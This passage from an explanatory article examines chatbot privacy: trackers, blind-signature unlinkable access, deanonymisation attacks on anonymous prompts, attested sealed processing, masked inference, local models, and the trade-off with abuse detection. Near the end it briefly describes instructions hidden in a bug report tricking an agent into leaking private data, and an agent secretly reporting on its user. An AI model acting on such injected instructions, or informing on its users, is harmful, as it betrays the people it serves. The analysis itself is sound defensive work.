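Before Bekos and colleagues submitted their paper, LeakyLM, ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers that had collected conversation data. TheLawGPT, a legal chatbot, corrected its settings after the researchers contacted it. Manus, Kimi, QuillBot and SciSpace passed the findings to their teams, and Genspark and ChatOn acknowledged them. Perplexity had already dropped Meta's tracker on 3 April, three days after users filed a class action in the United States. LeakyLM reports no response from xAI, which makes Grok.

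These changes suggest that chatbots can work without sending conversation data to trackers. They also mean the measurements may be partly out of date, since most of the tests took place in the spring.

*Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (IMDEA Networks, 2026) argues that the data sharing lacks a clear legal basis under the GDPR and that providers don't tell users enough about it. Several privacy policies mention analytics and "business partners" without explaining that these companies may receive information about conversations. The researchers reported their findings to data protection authorities, and Spain's regulator has asked for an EU-level review.

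## Technical means of keeping usage data from the provider

Technical methods can limit what a provider learns, whereas deletion rules and purpose limits govern data it already has. Users can send requests without an account or anything else that links one session to the next. Hardware can stop the provider's staff from reading a prompt while its servers answer it. Users can also run a model on their own machines. These methods can protect a single question well, but they protect much less when an agent has to log in to other services. They also remove data that providers use to detect abuse and study the effects of AI.

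### Access without an account

The Open Anonymity Project, started by the doctoral students Ken Liu and Erik Chi, offers a chat program that hides who is asking. The Open Anonymity Project's *Open Anonymity Station*, a guide to part of the software, describes four steps:

1. The user gets tickets from an issuer, which signs them without seeing them.
2. The user presents tickets to a server called a station, which checks the signature but can't tell who received the tickets.
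3. The station obtains a temporary access key from OpenRouter and gives it to the user.
4. The user sends prompts directly to the AI service with that key.

The tickets rely on blind signatures, an idea the cryptographer David Chaum developed in the 1980s. On paper, the user would seal a ticket in an envelope lined with carbon paper. The issuer would sign the envelope, and the signature would go through to the ticket inside. In the digital version that Apple uses for a similar purpose, the issuer has a public number *e* and a secret number *d*, chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* and then *d* gives the original number back. The user picks a ticket number *t* and a random number *r*. Leaving out some technical details, the exchange is:

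user sends: *t* × *r*^*e*

issuer returns: (*t* × *r*^*e*)^*d* = *t*^*d* × *r*

user divides by *r*: *t*^*d*

(All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large public number.) The result, *t*^*d*, is a valid signature on the ticket. The issuer has never seen *t*, so it can't recognise the ticket when someone spends it.

The Open Anonymity Project's *oa-chat* says that the provider can still read the prompts. It claims that an observer can't tell whether 100 requests came from 100 people or from one. That claim is too strong for requests in the same session, because they share a key. It also covers only the keys, and a prompt's text may reveal who wrote it.

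In an interview for Brave's *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, Liu distinguished prompts that are sensitive only because of who sent them from prompts whose content identifies the sender. Many people could ask where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto, but very few could paste in a particular CV and then have an hour of therapy. Dana's session would also identify her, because it names two of her employer's customers.

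### Matching anonymous prompts to their authors

*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a provider could name the author of an anonymous prompt. The test assumed that the provider had conversations from people's ordinary accounts, and that everyone then switched to a proxy, a go-between that removes names, internet addresses and timing. Some of the proxy's users had never had an account, so the provider also had to decide when not to name anyone.

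The study used 3,989 coding-agent conversations by 146 users, mostly with Claude Code, and 172,509 ChatGPT-style chats by 25,357 users. It included only what people had typed, with usernames, project names, file paths and web addresses removed from the coding data. The newest quarter of each dataset stood in for the anonymous prompts, and the older conversations stood in for the provider's records.

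The simplest attack converted each conversation into an embedding of 3,072 numbers, much as Clio does. It then matched each conversation to the most similar one in the provider's records and attributed both to the same author, unless the match was too uncertain.

| | Coding-agent users | Chat users |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the test whom the provider already knew | About 30 | About 500–1,500 |
| Known users correctly named at least once | 50–75% | Up to about 10% |
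| Same measure for random guessing | Up to 5% | Up to 1% |
| Unknown users wrongly given a name | Up to 10% | Up to 10% |

The coding result is alarming but comes from a very small group. A provider with millions of accounts would have far more people to tell apart. However, it would also receive the files and error messages that were left out of the test, which would make many projects easy to recognise.

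A provider would find the chat result hard to use. If 1,000 of a proxy's users had old accounts with the provider and 1,000 didn't, the provider would correctly identify about 100 of the first group and wrongly match about 100 of the second group to old accounts. It would also confuse some of the old account holders with each other. Matching became less reliable as the provider's records got older, so someone who switched to anonymous access a year ago would be harder to identify than someone who switched last week.

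Even without naming anyone, the provider could group conversations that probably had the same author. Pham and colleagues tested attacks that do this and scored the resulting groups from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The attacks scored about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines.

Writing style explains only part of this. A traditional method that counts four-character sequences did as well as the embeddings in some chat tests but worse on coding sessions. Embeddings also capture what a conversation is about, so Dana could change her punctuation and still be recognizable because she keeps asking about reminder emails.

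This helps explain why the defences failed. One program rewrote every prompt in formal language. The Open Anonymity Project's "scrubber" replaced names with placeholders and removed emoji and catchphrases. Neither greatly reduced the share of people identified. The scrubber did preserve meaning well, averaging about 4.8 out of 5 when a model judged its output. Pham and colleagues also added a message telling the embedding model that the conversation was about something else, such as beekeeping. This made conversations harder to group, but a provider could learn to spot the message and ignore it.

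Rewriting the text with differential privacy at ε = 100 per word, which is far too weak to offer a meaningful guarantee, made the text unintelligible. The attack still identified about 40–50% of the coding users.

People who publish a lot face a further risk, because a model may recognise their style from its training data. *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (2026) cites the writer Kelsey Piper's report that Claude Opus 4.7 could identify her from short snippets. The post says that in 2023 this kind of identification required custom code and a collection of texts by a small group of people, whereas now it requires only a single question. Most users have published much less than Piper, so her experience is weak evidence of their risk.

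### Sealed processing

A provider could protect the text itself by answering prompts on servers whose contents its staff can't access, like those Google uses for Recorder transcripts. Users would then need some way to check that staff don't have access.

Attestation provides that check. When a server starts, a security chip computes a fingerprint of its software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that never leaves the chip. The user's device confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches a version in a public log. The device encrypts the prompt only after both checks pass, and only the approved servers can decrypt it. If the operator installed a version that secretly kept copies, the fingerprint would no longer match and the device would not send anything.

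Apple introduced the best-documented system of this kind in 2024, for requests too demanding for the model on an iPhone or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers have no remote login for staff and no general-purpose logging, and they delete each request after answering it. Apple combines this with unlinkable access, in which blind-signed tokens replace the user's account and another company relays the traffic to hide the user's internet address. Equipment outside the sealed servers receives only limited information, such as what it needs to choose a model.

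Attestation proves which software is running, but someone still has to check what that software does. Apple publishes the finished programs but only part of the source code. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, took apart the software on Apple's devices and found that it follows the published protocol, with some exceptions:

- Tokens that should work only once worked two to five times.
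- The servers accepted tokens with invalid signatures, although Apple's published code contains a check for them.
- A value stored with each token could show which requests came from the same device, though only the sealed server receives everything needed to make the link.

These flaws show that a running system can differ from its documentation in ways that even its published code doesn't reveal, though none of them let anyone read a prompt.

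In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the system would also run on Google's servers, for tasks including tool use by agents. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. For the parts that could leak user data if someone tampered with them, attestation relies on security hardware from at least two independent companies. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

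Google has its own system, Private AI Compute. Google's Jay Yagnik, quoted in *Google Introduces Private A.I. Compute*, calls it "a secure, fortified space for processing your data" and says it handles information that people might expect to stay on their devices. Pham and colleagues list Meta's incognito AI chat on WhatsApp as another example of sealed processing.

These systems mainly serve their makers' own apps. When Dittmar and colleagues tested Apple's system, Apple offered no official way for other companies' software to use it, so Dana couldn't have run her coding agent on it.

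### What sealing costs when the model is also secret

Some customers want to hide their prompts from a provider such as Anthropic, which would want to hide its model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, from those customers. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Talaria, in which a sealed machine controlled by the customer handles the readable text and the provider's ordinary processors do the computationally heavy multiplication by the weights.

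Before sending data to those processors, the sealed machine adds a random mask. If *E* is the data, *M* the mask and *W* the weights, the provider computes:

(*E* + *M*) × *W* = *EW* + *MW*

The sealed machine then subtracts *MW* to get the answer. For example, if *E* is 7, *M* is 5 and *W* is 3, the provider receives 7 + 5 = 12 and returns 12 × 3 = 36, and the sealed machine subtracts 5 × 3 = 15 to get 21. The provider multiplies a fixed set of basic masks by the weights in advance. The sealed machine builds each new mask from these basic masks, so it can calculate *MW* from the products without knowing *W*.

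Without protection, an attacker could reconstruct over 97.5% of the tokens from the data passing through the provider's processors. Talaria reduced this to 1.34% for prompts without changing the model's answers.

However, these tests may have missed a weakness in the design, because their attacks weren't designed to exploit it. The provider knows the basic masks, and there are too few of them to disguise the data completely. Suppose the data were two numbers, 7 and 4, and the only basic mask added the same amount to both. The provider might receive 12 and 9. It wouldn't know the original numbers, but it would know that they differ by 3. According to the paper's appendix, masks of this restricted kind reveal information, yet the protocol in the main text produces them.

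The main drawback was slower responses. Ordinary servers save time by processing several customers' prompts together, but the sealed systems had to process each one separately. Users therefore waited longer for the first word of an answer, and the wait grew with prompt length. Delays rose most sharply with the number of customers when each customer had a sealed copy of the whole model. Talaria was faster than the other sealed designs, but Huang and colleagues tested it with at most 32 customers and measured the wait only for prompts of up to 256 tokens. A coding agent's request can contain many thousands of tokens, so the delay for agents remains unclear.

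### Running the model at home

A user who runs a model on their own laptop does not need to send prompts to a provider. Apple argues that keeping data only on users' devices also leaves attackers no central store to target.

Capable models are hard to run locally because they are large. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes of memory, more than most laptops have. Apple itself runs only some tasks locally. In Dittmar and colleagues' tests, its devices proofread and rewrote text locally but used the cloud for longer summaries and suggested email replies. Users had no setting that restricted them to local models, and the devices didn't tell them when a request went to the cloud.

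Dana's employer could instead buy a server and run an open-weight model for all its developers. This would keep the employer's plans from the provider, but it would also let the employer read and store its developers' sessions.

Liu suggests a compromise that he compares to a human secretary. A small model on the user's device, or on a sealed server, would have access to all the user's information and pass only the necessary details to a stronger model elsewhere. Dana's local model might send the stronger model a question about why scheduled jobs can run an hour late after a clock change, without mentioning dentists. This would work well for a question she could put to a stranger, but less well if the stronger model had to search the code for the fault.

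### When the agent has to log in

In *The future of Siri* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green argues that sealed processing protects an agent's user only as long as the agent doesn't contact anyone. Green's example is an agent that plans a business dinner for six. It reads the user's messages to learn who is free and who has an allergy, then has to search for a restaurant, book a table and invite the guests. A careless agent might send a search engine thirty facts about the guests, including some unrelated to food. If the company that designed the agent also runs the search engine, it could profit from that carelessness.

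The table applies the same test to Dana, whose agent has to log in to her company's issue tracker to read the clinic's complaint.

| Method | What the provider can still learn | What happens when the agent logs in |
|---|---|---|
| Unlinkable access | All the text, and the time and length of each request; the ticket seller sees the payment but can't match it to a session | The tracker's pages contain Dana's name and her company's, and the provider can read them |
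| Sealed processing | The number, timing and approximate size of requests; also the paying account, unless access is unlinkable | The provider can't read the pages, but the tracker's owner sees what the agent looked up |
| Local model | Nothing from the model itself; possibly telemetry or web lookups from the agent program | The tracker's owner sees what the agent looked up |

A single login can therefore undo unlinkable access, while sealed processing and local models still keep the text from the model's provider. But that provider may also run the outside service. If Dana's company used Google for email and calendar, Google would learn about a meeting with a clinic even if it couldn't read the prompt that led to it. Request sizes and timing can also reveal the task, as they often did in the experiments on encrypted traffic.

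An attacker can also trick an agent into sending out private data by hiding instructions in a message the agent reads, such as a bug report. The agent might follow them whether its model runs on an ordinary server, a sealed one or Dana's laptop.

### What abuse detection and research would lose

Anthropic found the campaigns to copy Claude largely by comparing accounts. If the laboratories had used unlinkable access, Anthropic would have seen thousands of temporary keys with no shared payment method or owner. It could still have refused individual harmful prompts and grouped prompts with nearly identical text. But it would have struggled to identify who sent them, and anyone it blocked could have returned with a new ticket.

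An automated classifier could still check each prompt on a sealed server, but staff couldn't read a flagged session to see whether the classifier was right. A user could remove a classifier that ran on their own machine.

Each method would limit research differently. With unlinkable access, a provider could still count topics but couldn't follow a user for a month, as OpenAI did to assign personas, or link sessions to survey answers, as Anthropic did. Sealed servers could still release noisy totals, like those from Google's Recorder app, but researchers would find it harder to learn why a category looked wrong. Sessions on local models would be missing from the statistics. If privacy-conscious people and companies switched first, the remaining data would also be less representative.

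Supporters of stronger privacy can reply that the records used to identify an attacker also reveal a customer's next product, and that a court can't order a provider to hand over text it never had. Determined attackers already use fake accounts, and some can run open-weight models that nobody monitors. Green adds that monitoring could expand. An agent with access to someone's messages could report suspected crimes to the authorities, and getting a helpful assistant to do this would mostly require changing its instructions.

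These arguments are strong, but Anthropic's bans on the laboratories' fake accounts show that account checks have some use. A check that stops only careless or less skilled attackers may still prevent serious harm, especially if a model makes them much more capable.

Some designs give the provider a little control over abuse without identifying users. Apple limits how many tokens a device can obtain and can stop issuing them to a device that abuses the system. Apple also includes a longer-lasting token in each encrypted request so that it could act against abuse in future.

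*ZK API Usage Credits*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would have users pay a deposit and lose it if they exceeded their limit. Each request would reveal one point on a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the user's secret key. Many lines pass through any one point, so a single point wouldn't reveal the key, but spending the same credit twice would reveal two points on the same line, which is enough to calculate it. For example, the points (2, 17) and (5, 26) lie on the line *y* = 11 + 3*x*, so the key is 11.

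Charging the exact cost of each request could still reveal the request's length. A reply to *ZK API Usage Credits* suggests a few fixed price classes instead, which would raise the cost by an estimated 20–40% because users would pay for tokens they didn't need.

Limits like these can slow a copying campaign that needs millions of answers, but they don't stop a person who needs only one dangerous answer. In that case, the provider would have to rely on the model to refuse. A provider could reduce that risk by offering anonymous or sealed access only to its less capable models, much as Anthropic restricts zero data retention for its strongest ones.
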